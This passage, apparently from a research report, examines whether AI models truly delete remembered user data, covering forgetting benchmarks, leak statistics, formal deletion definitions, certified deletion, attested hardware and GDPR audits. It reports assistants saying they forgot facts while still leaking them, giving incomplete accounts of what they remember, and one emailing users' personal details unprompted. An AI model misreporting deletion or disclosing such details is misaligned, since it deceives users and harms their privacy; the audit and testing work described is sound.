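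Other tests of instructions point the same way. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICF-Bench, about 2,000 conversations in which a model has to disregard some of what it has read and keep using the rest. Models did well when they had nothing to disregard and struggled when they did. Models with better memory weren't better at leaving things out, so a company can't expect a model that remembers more to solve the problem. According to Xie and colleagues, even the strongest models in ICF-Bench leaked a substantial fraction of what they were supposed to suppress. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reported limited success in telling older models to ignore earlier input. The models kept giving values that later ones had replaced.

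ForgetBench's *Benchmark // Instructed Forgetting* (2026) tests models that people actually use. In June 2026, ten of them received combined scores between 64.0 and 83.4 out of 100 for forgetting something in a conversation while staying useful. GPT-5.5 had the lowest combined score but did best, with 89.5, on a separate measure of whether a model leaks what it was told to forget. That would be consistent with a model that avoids leaks by becoming less helpful. ForgetBench has only 42 test items and no named author, so it is weak evidence for any ranking.

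### A benchmark that the best systems pass

The best systems do far better on ForgetEval, which *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) introduced a few months before BEMULA was published. Its harder part has 385 cases. In each, the test program stores some facts, calls the memory software's functions for replacing, retiring or deleting them, and then runs one search. The case passes if the top ten results contain every string that should have survived and none of the forbidden ones.

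Many cases test whether the software picks out the right records. It may have to delete transaction TXN-12345 and leave TXN-123456 alone, or find a person whose name appears in two alphabets. Stores that matched words by fixed rules passed 63 per cent of the cases. When Yang let a language model choose which records each command should affect, the pass rate rose to 91.7 per cent with the store Lethe and 93.2 per cent with the store LangGraph. The extra step cost about 17 cents for all 385 cases.

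Yang's organisation, DeepLethe, makes Lethe, but the rival store did slightly better with the same help, so the result doesn't look biased towards DeepLethe's own product. The high scores depend on who wrote the cases. When four outsiders at another institute wrote 77 new ones from a description of the categories, the same two combinations passed only 45.5 and 50.6 per cent. Part of that drop comes from the scoring. All the main systems failed 23 of the new cases, and Yang attributes 15 of those to the string matching or to badly aimed deletion commands.

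String matching can also be too generous, because it misses rewordings such as "a seizure condition".

The check covers only the top ten search results, so a store that soft-deletes records can also pass. Lethe itself has one state for retired records, which Yang describes as "submerged but logged", and another for erased records. It keeps a log of changes that lets developers query earlier states. The forbidden string is missing from the top ten results whether the record is retired or erased, so passing doesn't show whether the record still exists.

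### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The gap between 1.5 and 93.2 per cent mostly reflects what each benchmark asks of the software.

| | BEMULA | ForgetEval |
|---|---|---|
| How the request arrives | As a sentence in a chat | As a direct call to a deletion function |
| What the software must work out | That the user wants something deleted, and which records to delete | Which records to delete |
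| What the grader reads | The assistant's answers | The text of ten search results |
| What counts as a pass | About 15 correct answers | One search with the right strings present and absent |
| Best result | 1.5% of requests | 93.2% of cases |

ForgetEval and BEMULA both tested Mem0. It passed 68.3 per cent of the ForgetEval cases when the test program called its functions directly and its own language model was switched off, and 43.6 per cent when that model determined how to store each new fact. In BEMULA, where Mem0 also had to recognise the request, it passed none of the 135. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that a good part of the difficulty lies in turning a user's sentence into the right deletion command.

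Ana's case is closer to ForgetEval if she uses a delete button, and closer to BEMULA if she types "please forget." The button is more likely to work. A tester should try both, in separate accounts, because a company's button may work well even if its assistant only says it will forget.

Neither benchmark can establish that the data are gone. BEMULA's questions are much harder to pass, but an assistant that kept every fact and never revealed one would still get full marks.

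### How many questions are enough

Suppose the tester asks 60 questions after the deadline, and the assistant never names Dr Vantreese. If a suppressed fact leaks with probability $p$ each time, and the answers are independent of each other, the chance of silence in all $n$ answers is

$$P(\text{silence}) = (1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 5 per cent for $n = 60$ gives the highest leak rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

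$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If none of 60 answers reveals the fact, the tester can put the leak rate below about 5 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one leak in more than 95 out of 100 such tests. Dividing three by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, which here is also 5 per cent.

Sixty questions are enough to detect suppression as unreliable as the kind in BEMULA, but not suppression that leaks the fact once in 100 answers. The chance that such a system leaks nothing in 60 answers is $0.99^{60}$, or about 55 per cent.

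| Leak rate per answer | Chance of 60 silent answers | Questions needed for a 95% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |
| 0, as with a filter that always works | 100% | No number is enough |

An assistant that Ana uses 20 times a day would produce about 7,300 answers a year. Even if each answer had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking her epilepsy, the assistant would mention it about seven times a year.

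The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which they rarely are. Xie and colleagues treat each conversation, rather than each question, as the independent unit when they calculate uncertainty, because all the questions about one conversation depend on the same history. A tester who asks 60 questions by repeating six wordings ten times each has a similar problem. If the wording alone decides whether the fact leaks, the tester has made only six observations, and six answers without a leak rule out only leak rates above 39 per cent.

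Repeating a question can still help, because an assistant usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models trained to forget material in their weights. The researchers asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be number 666. When the models always chose the most likely word, their answers were irrelevant or nonsensical. When the researchers drew 64 answers with some randomness, models trained with each of the three forgetting methods shown gave the right number, 669, at least once. In almost all the tests, the chance of a leak rose sharply with the number of answers. The experiments didn't involve memory stores, but an assistant that suppresses a stored fact by instruction generates its words in the same way.

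The bus route also shows why a canary must be hard to guess. Even a model that the researchers had retrained without the article gave 669 in one of its 64 answers, and 669 is a plausible replacement for 666. If a fact is guessable, a tester who asks often enough will eventually get a "leak" from an assistant that doesn't have it stored. This is why the test includes an account that was never given the fact.

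### What a leak or a silence proves

If the assistant names Dr Vantreese after the deadline, and the name appears in none of the tester's questions, the company has kept it somewhere. One such answer is enough to show this, even if many earlier answers left the name out. But it doesn't show where the assistant found the name, which could have been in a saved memory, an old chat that the tester forgot to delete, or a connected app. The tester should therefore record the date, the exact question and the full answer, and check every source again before accusing the company.

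Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose that before the test Ana considers three explanations equally likely: the company deleted the fact, it hid the record behind a filter that always works, or it gave the model an instruction that fails once in 100 answers. Sixty silent answers are certain under the first two explanations and have a 55 per cent chance under the third, so they raise the probability of deletion only from 33 to 39 per cent. The filter is still as likely as deletion, and would be even after 6,000 silent answers.

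A model can even compute the answer and not give it. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained several older models to withhold facts on request and then examined their internal calculations. The models computed the correct answer in their middle layers and switched to a refusal only in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in memory stores, where residual recovery stayed far above native recovery. Both findings came from looking inside the system. A leak can prove to Ana that the assistant has kept her diagnosis, but she needs evidence from inside the provider to establish that it is gone.

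## What proof of deletion would require

Suppose the company sends Ana a signed statement in July: "We have deleted your diagnosis and everything derived from it." She wants a proof that convinces her even if she doesn't trust the company. No such proof exists for ordinary digital data unless she accepts some further assumption.

### The copying argument

Two hypothetical companies each hold a note of Ana's diagnosis. On 1 June, one deletes every copy. The other saves the note to a spare disk, locks the disk in a drawer, and then deletes every other copy exactly as the first company did.

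1. A copy of a digital text is as good as the original, and copying leaves no mark on the original.
2. The dishonest company can therefore send Ana every message that the honest one can send, including statements, signatures, logs and answers to her questions.
3. If both can send the same messages, no message tells her which company she is dealing with.

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, conclude that proving deletion to a user is impossible in general. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, note that someone who returns a locked safe can't reach its contents, even if they later get the key, whereas someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy.

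The argument assumes that the company had the data in readable form, that the data can be copied, and that the company has room for a copy and can run a program to make one. Most technical proofs of deletion remove one of these assumptions. The alternative is to assume the company is honest and check only whether it deleted the data correctly. Much of the software in the earlier tests was meant to delete data and didn't, so even this weaker standard is hard to meet.

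### What an honest company has to achieve

Garg and colleagues wrote their definition of deletion for honest companies. It requires that, after a deletion, the company be in the same state it would have been in if it had never received the data.

In the real history, a requester $\mathcal{Y}$ gives the company $\mathcal{X}$ some data and later asks it to delete them. The environment $\mathcal{Z}$ is everyone else, including anyone who tries to find out what the data were. The requester can stand for just one part of a person, so here $\mathcal{Y}$ covers the messages in which Ana mentions or relies on her epilepsy, and her other messages belong to $\mathcal{Z}$. In the imagined history, $\mathcal{Y}$ stays silent, so Ana never mentions epilepsy and never asks anyone to forget it.

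A procedure $D$ then receives the contents of the company's memory and everything the environment has seen, and it tries to tell which history produced them. The company complies if, for every such procedure,

$$\left|\Pr[D(state_{\mathcal{X}}^{R}, view_{\mathcal{Z}}^{R})=1] - \Pr[D(state_{\mathcal{X}}^{I}, view_{\mathcal{Z}}^{I})=1]\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $R$ marks the real history, $I$ the imagined one, and $\varepsilon$ is a negligibly small number.

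Instruction-based suppression fails by the largest possible margin. Let $D$ output 1 if it finds an entry in the company's storage linking Ana to epilepsy. It always outputs 1 in the real history and 0 in the imagined one, so the difference is 1. Soft deletion fails by the same margin because row 17 is still in storage.

| What the company did | What gives the real history away |
|---|---|
| Told the model not to mention the diagnosis | The note, and the instruction |
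| Soft-deleted the note | Row 17, with its deletion date |
| Physically deleted the note | The memory summary and the April plan |
| Also deleted everything derived from it | A gap in the numbering between rows 16 and 18 |
| Also closed the gap, but kept a record of the request | The record, since in the imagined history she never asked |
| Also deleted the record | Nothing |

A filter that always works can make the environment's view identical in both histories, but it leaves the company's memory different.

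The definition is stricter than the law, which expects a company to keep some proof of the request. Garg and colleagues offer the definition as one reading of what the law could reasonably require, and don't claim that the law does require this.

### Layouts that reveal a deletion

*Practical Foundations of History Independence* (2015) points out that even after secure deletion, the arrangement of the remaining records can show that a deleted one once existed, as the gap between rows 16 and 18 does.

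Suppose a store has ten slots, and a fixed rule assigns each note to one of them. If that slot is taken, the note goes into the next free one. The rule assigns the notes on Ana's epilepsy and her nut allergy to slot 3. The epilepsy note was stored first, so the allergy note went into slot 4, and it stays there after the company deletes the epilepsy note. Someone inspecting the store can infer that slot 3 once held another note, and can test which illnesses the rule would assign to that slot.

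A data structure is history-independent if its layout depends only on what it now contains. An alphabetical list that closes the gap after each deletion has this property, because it looks the same whether a note was deleted or never added.

Search indexes for embeddings usually lack this property, because the links between vectors depend on which vectors were in the index when the software added each one. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) compares an index after a deletion with one that never held the item. Deleted items still affected search results, and searches that passed through their remains took 15.69 milliseconds longer. An outsider could in principle measure such a delay.

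*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) makes a similar comparison inside a language model, Gemma 3. As the model reads a conversation, it computes lists of numbers that it uses when answering. Ramesh's system records which lists belong to which exchange and excludes them on request. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange. The exchange may have influenced later parts of the conversation, much as Ana's diagnosis influenced her April plan.

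### When other people already have the data

Garg and colleagues' definition does not allow the company to show a person's data to others. That suits a private memory, but no public bulletin board could satisfy it. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition based on control instead of secrecy. It allows the company's state and behaviour after a deletion to depend on the person's data only to the extent that those data have already affected other people.

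Their test works by replay:

1. Run the real history and record every message that other people sent to the company.
2. Send the same messages to a fresh copy of the company's system, with the person absent.
3. Choose the fresh system's random numbers so that its state can match the real one, provided that they still look like ordinary random numbers.
4. Check that the two states are the same, except with some very small probability.

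Suppose the friend who received Ana's holiday plan pasted it into his own chat with the same assistant. His copy may stay because his message is part of the replay. Her hidden note and any instruction that names her epilepsy must be removed, because a replay without Ana would not produce them. The looser definition therefore allows copies that other people made, but not suppression by the company.

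Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single person's data noticeably changes the result. Cohen and colleagues also show that, under their definition, a company that trains this way and then deletes the training data can leave the model unchanged when someone asks for deletion. If Ana's company had done so in May, the definition would not require it to change that model.

*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) also separates deletion from secrecy, and shows that history-independent data structures meet its definition of deletion-compliance.

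### Devices with no room for a copy

A proof of secure erasure removes the assumption that there is room for a copy. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe it as a protocol in which a device gives a verifier evidence that it has erased its memory. The earliest software version, which Perito and Tsudik published in 2010, is simple:

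1. The verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold.
2. The device must return a short code computed from all the data, using the last part as the key.
3. It can't start until the key arrives, so it has to store everything that came before. This overwrites the old contents.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran seven of these protocols on three small chips of the kind used in connected gadgets. All seven were feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds.

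Most older protocols fail if the device can get help from another computer. Bursuc and colleagues address this by timing the replies, so that a distant helper would be too slow. In one example, 71 timed rounds verify that 90 per cent of an 8-kilobyte memory has been erased, and a cheating device has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

None of this applies to Ana's company, because outsiders don't know how much storage it has, and it can always buy another disk. The protocol would also overwrite every other user's notes. Even on a small device, the proof covers only the memory the device has now, not data it sent elsewhere before the test.

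### Data that nobody can copy

In general, quantum states can't be copied. Broadbent and Islam use this to let the recipient of an encrypted message prove that he has deleted it.

The sender stores random bits in quantum particles, using one of two encodings for each and keeping the choice secret. Reading a particle in the wrong encoding gives a random result and destroys the original bit. Bits in one encoding hide the message, and bits in the other serve as checks. To delete the message, the recipient reads every particle in the check encoding and returns the results. A recipient who cheats by reading every particle in the message encoding has to guess the check bits. With 20 check bits and no allowance for errors, this works about once in a million attempts.

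The certificate shows the sender that the recipient can't recover the message, even if he later obtains the key. This works only if he doesn't have the key before he produces the certificate. Otherwise he could decrypt the message without disturbing the particles, write it down, and still produce a valid certificate. An assistant has to read Ana's notes to use them, so a certificate couldn't prove to her that no copy remained. The method suits an encrypted archive that the provider never opens.

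Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, remove the user's need for quantum equipment, although the server still needs it. Anyone can check the deletion certificates. The method also extends to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without reading it. In principle, an assistant could use an encrypted diagnosis without reading it and later prove that it had deleted the diagnosis, but that would require running a language model under encryption on a quantum server.

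### Keys that stay inside a device

Cryptographic erasure requires destroying every copy of the note's key instead of every copy of the note. A hardware security module is a protected device that creates and uses keys internally. If a key never leaves the module, there is only one copy to destroy.

NCC Group (2024), a security consultancy, reviewed an arrangement of this kind for Google's cloud disks. One key encrypted the data on the disk, and a second key, which never left the module, encrypted the first. The reviewers found no issues with how the system handled the disk's key. That key did go to the protected memory of the machine using the disk, and the machine removed it when the session ended.

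If someone trusts the maker of such a module and the auditor, destroying a key in it can convince them that the encrypted copies are unreadable, but a readable copy could still exist.

Ameur and colleagues argue that their system, Linera, lets an operator show that no key to a forgotten message exists anywhere. Their security proof assumes that the attacker never saw the system's secret state before the deletion request. This is plausible for a thief who breaks in after the request, but not for the company, which already held that state and could have copied it. They suggest keeping the state in a hardware security module, which would make such copying much harder.

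### Hardware that reports which program is running

Attested hardware makes it harder for the company to run a program that copies Ana's data. When the machine starts, its chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a built-in key. Ana's phone can compare that hash with the hash of a published program and send nothing if they differ. If the published program can't save or export her data, the company would have to defeat the hardware or exploit a flaw to copy it.

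Apple built a service for AI requests on this principle. In *Private Cloud Compute*, it promises not to retain personal data after responding, even in logs or for debugging. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software images of every production build, so outside researchers can look for code that keeps data. They still have to trust the hardware. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) says that the promise not to retain data can hold when a model only answers requests, but not if the system is also used for training.

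Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The requirements are the same, but the hardware now includes NVIDIA and Intel processors and a Google security chip, so users depend on more manufacturers.

Google's service, Private AI Compute, keeps inputs and results only as long as it needs them to answer a request, according to InfoQ (2025). Outsiders could check less of it at launch. Google said that an external auditor had validated the design and that deeper independent verification was still planned.

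Users therefore rely heavily on the auditor. Google hired NCC Group to review selected aspects of the system (*Public Report*, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that the reviewers found three issues in the attestation mechanism and a timing weakness that could unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the timing weakness as low risk. NCC Group (2025) concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", which is the exception the copying argument concerns.

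Services that keep nothing also can't remember Ana's diagnosis from March to April. A company could get around this by storing the memory on her phone and sending the relevant notes to an attested server with each question. She could then delete the lasting copy herself.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect changes to past records. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who saved the old root can detect the change. To show that an entry is in the log, the company supplies only the hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. *Right to History* (2026) cites a log of 80 million events in which such a proof takes 3 kilobytes.

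The log shows that the company hasn't altered what it recorded, but it can't show that the company recorded everything. A dishonest company wouldn't log a copy it kept on a spare disk.

Logs also conflict with deletion, because nothing is ever removed from them. In *MemLineage* (2026), deleting a memory adds a marker with the entry's number and the reason for the deletion, while the original entry's hash stays. If the reason were "user wants her epilepsy forgotten", the log would still record that she has epilepsy. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a log of chats in which the user and the server both sign each new state, including deletions. The log replaces a deleted chat's hash with one that marks the deletion but still commits to what was there before.

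Both designs fail Garg and colleagues' definition because any proof that something was deleted also shows that it existed. The company can reduce this conflict by giving Ana the detailed receipt and keeping only a neutral record.

### Why a model's weights can't settle the question

The company might train a model on Ana's chats and later claim to have removed their influence. Thudi and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that an auditor can't confirm this from the weights, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

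Training changes weights in small steps, each based on the average effect of several texts. Suppose Ana's chat would raise one weight by 4 and another text would raise it by 2, for an average of 3. Two unrelated texts with effects of 1 and 5 give the same average. The company could train on Ana's chat and present a training record that lists the other two texts. Real models have far too many weights to match this easily, but Thudi and colleagues showed that substitutes can come close. They concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure a company ran, so an auditor has to examine the procedure.

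A later paper, *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), also says that definitions based on comparison with a retrained model generally can't be audited, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. Such a test may show that the outputs no longer depend on the data, but not that the company has deleted the data or the old model.

Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026), in *FHorgEt*, make the same objection to mathematical proofs that a company carried out unlearning correctly. They propose keeping the data encrypted throughout training, use and unlearning, and dividing the work among several servers. The guarantee holds if at least one server is honest. The method removes the assumption that the company had the data in readable form, but the company would have to adopt it before training on anyone's chats.

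### Deletion receipts for assistants' memories

Some developers of memory software now issue receipts. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes one of the more careful designs:

1. The software lists every store that may hold the fact.
2. It writes a tombstone for the fact, then tells each store to delete its entries.
3. It queries each store again to confirm that the entries are gone.
4. It seals the results with a code computed from a secret key that belongs to the installation.

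The receipt reports full erasure only if every store passes. Because the software checks the stores after running the delete command, it can catch many ordinary failures. But it doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines, and on older databases the seal uses no key, so anyone could forge it. Even with a key, the operator who issues the receipt controls the installation that seals it. The receipt is useful to someone who runs the software on their own computer, but Ana, as the customer of a company that runs it, learns only what the company's software reported.

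According to *MMLA* (2026), a sealed receipt shows that nobody has altered it since it was issued, but not that its contents are true, that the key is safe or that the code works correctly.

*Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) proposes certificates to show that a search didn't use deleted vectors, which is a narrower claim than that the data was deleted. When software hides deleted vectors from search results, the search may still compare each query with them. In an audit of one common index with 70 per cent of its vectors deleted, all 100 queries checked were still compared with deleted vectors. In Ana's case, a question about driving could still be compared with her hidden epilepsy note. The proposed system skips deleted vectors and issues a record of every vector it compared, which an independent verifier can check against the list of deletions. A record that passed this check would be good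 evidence that a search didn't use her note, but the note could still be in storage.

### Why the proof has to start before the data arrive

The mechanisms prove different things to different people.

| Mechanism | What it can prove | To whom | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of secure erasure | A device has overwritten its memory | Whoever runs the test | The memory size is known, and no copy left earlier |
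| Quantum certified deletion | The recipient can't decrypt the data any more | The sender, or anyone in newer schemes | The recipient didn't have the key before deleting |
| Key destruction in a hardware module | Encrypted copies are unreadable | People who trust the module and its auditor | No key left the module, and no readable copy exists |
| Attested hardware | Which program received the data | The user's device, and researchers who study the program | The chip and the program have no exploitable flaw |
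| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered the recorded events | Anyone who noted an earlier root | The company recorded every relevant event |
| Deletion receipt | The software looked for the data and found none | Whoever runs the software | The code is correct and covers every store |

For an assistant that has to read its users' notes, the most convincing proof today would combine attested software that can't export the notes with keys that exist only inside protected hardware. Ana would still have to trust the chip makers and the people who examined the program, but she would no longer have to rely on the company's word alone.

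Both protections would have to be in place before she typed her first message about epilepsy. If the company introduced them on 1 June, they could cover what she told the assistant from then on, but they couldn't show whether anyone had copied her diagnosis in the three months before.

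## What evidence a user or an auditor can ask for

Ana can't get proof that the company never made a secret copy, but she can get evidence that would expose most ordinary failures, such as a hidden row or a forgotten backup. European law requires the company to be able to produce that evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to follow the Regulation's basic principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. One of those principles, storage limitation, lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its purposes require. If a supervisory authority asks what happened to Ana's note, the company therefore has to show that it deleted the note, even if the authority hasn't found it. In its advice on backups, the EDPB likewise tells controllers to verify that data has been erased and to be able to demonstrate it.

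The CJEU applied Article 5(2) in a 2023 case about a data breach at Bulgaria's tax agency, and held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. The same burden of proof probably applies to a deleted note, although the case wasn't about erasure.

Article 5(2) doesn't oblige the company to show its proof to Ana. A supervisory authority can demand access to the company's systems. An employer that buys an assistant for its staff can usually audit the supplier, because the GDPR requires contracts with data processors to allow audits. Ana has to rely on her right of access, on Article 19 and, if those fail, on a complaint.

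### Requests Ana can make

1. Save the promise. Ana should take dated screenshots of the control, the help page and the assistant's reply. Companies rewrite these pages, and she may later need to show what the button promised on 1 June.

2. Ask for a copy of her data before deleting anything, if she can wait. The EDPB counts it as good practice for controllers to offer this, because people can then see what an erasure would cover. The copy also gives her something to compare with later. It may take a month to arrive, so she may want to hide the note in the meantime.

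3. Delete the fact from every place the provider lists. For ChatGPT, that means everything on OpenAI's list, from saved memories to connected apps.

4. Send a written erasure request through the company's privacy form, and keep a copy.

5. Wait until the last deletion date the company has given, then file an access request and compare the two replies.

The erasure request could read:

> Please erase the health information your assistant saved about me on 2 March, and everything your systems made from it. Please tell me which copies you have deleted, which remain, why you are keeping them and when you will delete each one. Include backups, logs, search indexes and any records you have only marked as deleted. Please also name everyone you disclosed the information to.

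This wording identifies the note by its date and leaves out the word "epilepsy", so the letter doesn't put another copy of the diagnosis in a support inbox. If the company needs the word to search for other copies, Ana can supply it and ask the company to delete the correspondence afterwards.

### What the company has to answer

Article 15 entitles Ana to know whether the company processes her data, and to receive the data if it does. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 15* lists what else the company must tell her, including its purposes, the recipients, the storage periods and the source of the data. Storage counts as processing, so the reply should include hidden notes as well as visible ones. According to Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests*, the EDPB's 2022 draft guidelines also applied the right of access to data a company derives from other data, which would include a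 line in a memory summary.

A company can't easily claim that it is unable to find the note. Loomba and Leong point out that what an application saves for later is usually in storage the company can identify and query, unlike the contents of a trained model.

Ana may be able to get the database rows themselves. Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR* quotes a CJEU judgment of May 2023 under which a copy can include extracts from databases if the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively. Ana has a good argument that she needs the rows, because only they show whether the company filled in a deletion date but left the text in place.

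Ana's right to data in backups is less certain. The EDPB's 2022 draft guidelines would have required companies, where technically feasible, to provide data that exist only in a backup, and the European Tech Alliance's *Reaction to the EDPB’s Draft Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* urged the EDPB to reconsider. But Ana only needs to know that the backup exists and when it expires, and a company that must state its storage periods has little excuse for omitting this.

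Under Article 19, a company that erases data must tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) contains the same duty. The recipients could include a cloud host and the supplier of the memory software.

The assistant may itself have sent the fact to other people. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants with two invented users, each described by 83 personal details. In one experiment, Gemini sent emails that disclosed 59 of the 83 details to the recipient at least once, although the conversations that led to the emails didn't contain those details. A company could argue that the user made those disclosures, so Ana should also search her own sent mail.

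An access reply has a serious weakness because the company's own software compiles it. If the export program skips rows with a deletion date, as the assistant's search does, the reply will omit the hidden note, and the employee who sends it may believe it is complete. Ana's letter therefore mentions records that the company has only marked as deleted, and her access request should mention them too.

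If the company told Ana it had erased everything and the access copy still contains her diagnosis, she has the contradiction in writing. If the copy omits the diagnosis and the assistant later names it, the access reply was incomplete. Two replies that agree are better evidence than a chat message, since a company risks more by answering a legal request falsely, but both still come from the company.

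### Why the memory page and the assistant's word are weak evidence

Ana shouldn't skip the letters just because she can open the memory page or ask the assistant what it remembers, since both checks can miss details. Jarin and colleagues measured how much they miss. In June and July 2026 they mentioned the invented users' details in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything, and then counted how many of the 83 details each check brought up with chat history switched off.

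| Assistant | Memory page | "What do you remember about me?" | A question about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

In tests, ChatGPT's memory page showed little more than half of the details that specific questions revealed. Claude's page matched what specific questions revealed, but Claude's own account of what it remembered left out about three quarters of those details. Anthropic and Google have both changed their memory pages since then, so the gaps may be different now.

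Asking about a specific fact can also fail to show that an assistant remembers it. With all memory switched on, Replika revealed no health details when the researchers asked for them directly, but revealed them every time a task called for them.

The researchers also deleted everything and asked again. Leak rates for direct questions were still 26.7 per cent for ChatGPT, 23.8 for Copilot, 13.4 for Replika and 0.6 for Claude. Gemini leaked facts only when asked manipulative questions. These results show that an assistant can go on using facts after its user has deleted everything the settings offer. They don't establish that deletion failed, because the researchers waited only 48 hours and OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days for some deletions.

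### What an auditor can check

An auditor with access to the company's systems can trace a deletion request from the user's click to the last copy of the data. The auditor first needs a map of every place where the company keeps users' text or anything computed from it, with the retention period and deletion method for each. The EDPB recommends such a map. Some of the controllers in its investigation couldn't identify all the data a request covered, and one assumed that requests never covered emails.

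Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has gone further for assistants that act on their own in its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to APD's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*, the AEPD also wants companies to be able to locate personal data in prompts and other intermediate material. NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance* says companies should catalogue an agent's memory so that they can search it by content and erase or restrict what they find. An auditor can test the company's data map by holding one conversation in a test account, listing every table, file and log that changes, and recording any that the map omits as a finding.

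The next thing to ask for is the code that runs when someone presses "Forget", along with the code that runs when someone types the word, which may be different. A manual for the memory software is not enough, because the application may have to handle part of the deletion. Wang and colleagues note that Mem0, for example, leaves it to the application to keep deletions and audit records consistent. The auditor should check what happens when one store is briefly offline. If the search index is offline and the program doesn't retry the failed command, the note is deleted from the table but stays in the index, and the assistant may already have told the user that it was gone.

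An auditor can read the code to learn what should happen after a deletion request, but has to search the databases to find out what did. The auditor should draw a random sample from the full list of deletion requests, because a company that chooses its own examples will choose good ones. For each request, an engineer searches for the record without the filter on deletion dates, in the live table, the replicas, any history table and the index. If none of 100 sampled requests left a copy, the auditor can put the failure rate below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That figure describes the process in general, so checking whether Ana's note is gone still requires a search for her note.

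Purge jobs, the programs that delete hidden records on a schedule, should log what they selected, what they deleted and any errors. If users deleted 1,204 notes in May and the log shows that the job purged 1,198 of them in June, the company has to explain the other six. Comparing each note's record number is safer than comparing totals, because a job that ran twice could hide the difference.

For backups, the auditor needs a list of each backup's creation and expiry dates, and confirmation from the storage supplier that the expired ones are gone. Restoring one backup on an isolated machine will show whether the company reapplies later deletions before anyone uses the data. If the company relies on destroying encryption keys instead, it should supply the destruction record and a list of every copy of the key, including backups of keys. It must also show that the old backups were encrypted.

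To check for derived copies, an auditor should ask for the company's record of what went into each prompt. Saleh and colleagues tested this by removing or rebuilding every summary that their records linked to the deleted message, after which they could no longer recover the secret. However, their test system was designed to keep complete records, which a company may not have. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined models that look up facts in an outside database. The models almost never gave a deleted answer when they couldn't search, but in one set-up 13.6 per cent of the deleted answers came back through the database because the deletion had missed other names and wordings. An auditor who searches Ana's records for "epilepsy" should therefore also search for "seizure" and "lamotrigine".

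An auditor can combine all this in a larger version of the two-account test, searching the stores instead of only asking questions:

1. The auditor opens test accounts, plants an invented fact in each and lets the assistant use it.
2. Before deleting anything, the auditor checks that a direct search of the stores finds every planted fact.
3. The auditor asks the assistant to forget the facts in half the accounts.
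4. After the deadline, the auditor repeats the search in all of them, then gives a model whatever remains and asks it for the fact.

The auditor should read the raw answers from the last step as well as the score. Saleh and colleagues found that a scoring program could record a failure even though the model had given the secret, because the secret was in a field the program didn't read.

What the auditor compares the result with also matters. Ramesh's software passed all 32 checks that it had made the intended edit, but an attack could still detect that the memory had once held the record. A company's code can pass such a check even if the deletion was designed too narrowly.

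### What the standards cover

The ISO and IEC standards guideline on deleting personal data, ISO/IEC 27555 (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2021), defines deletion in a way that rules out suppression. It describes deletion as eliminating the bit patterns or something comparable, "not simply marking or moving the data to be hidden". Reconstructing the data must take excessive effort. European standards bodies adopted the guideline unchanged in March 2025.

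The draft second edition, which ISO/IEC (2026) put to a vote that ended on 21 August, keeps that sentence. It recommends deleting data from all systems and storage locations, including suppliers'. It states that removing a single item from a backup is often impractical, and recommends keeping backups only briefly and deleting expired data again after a restore.

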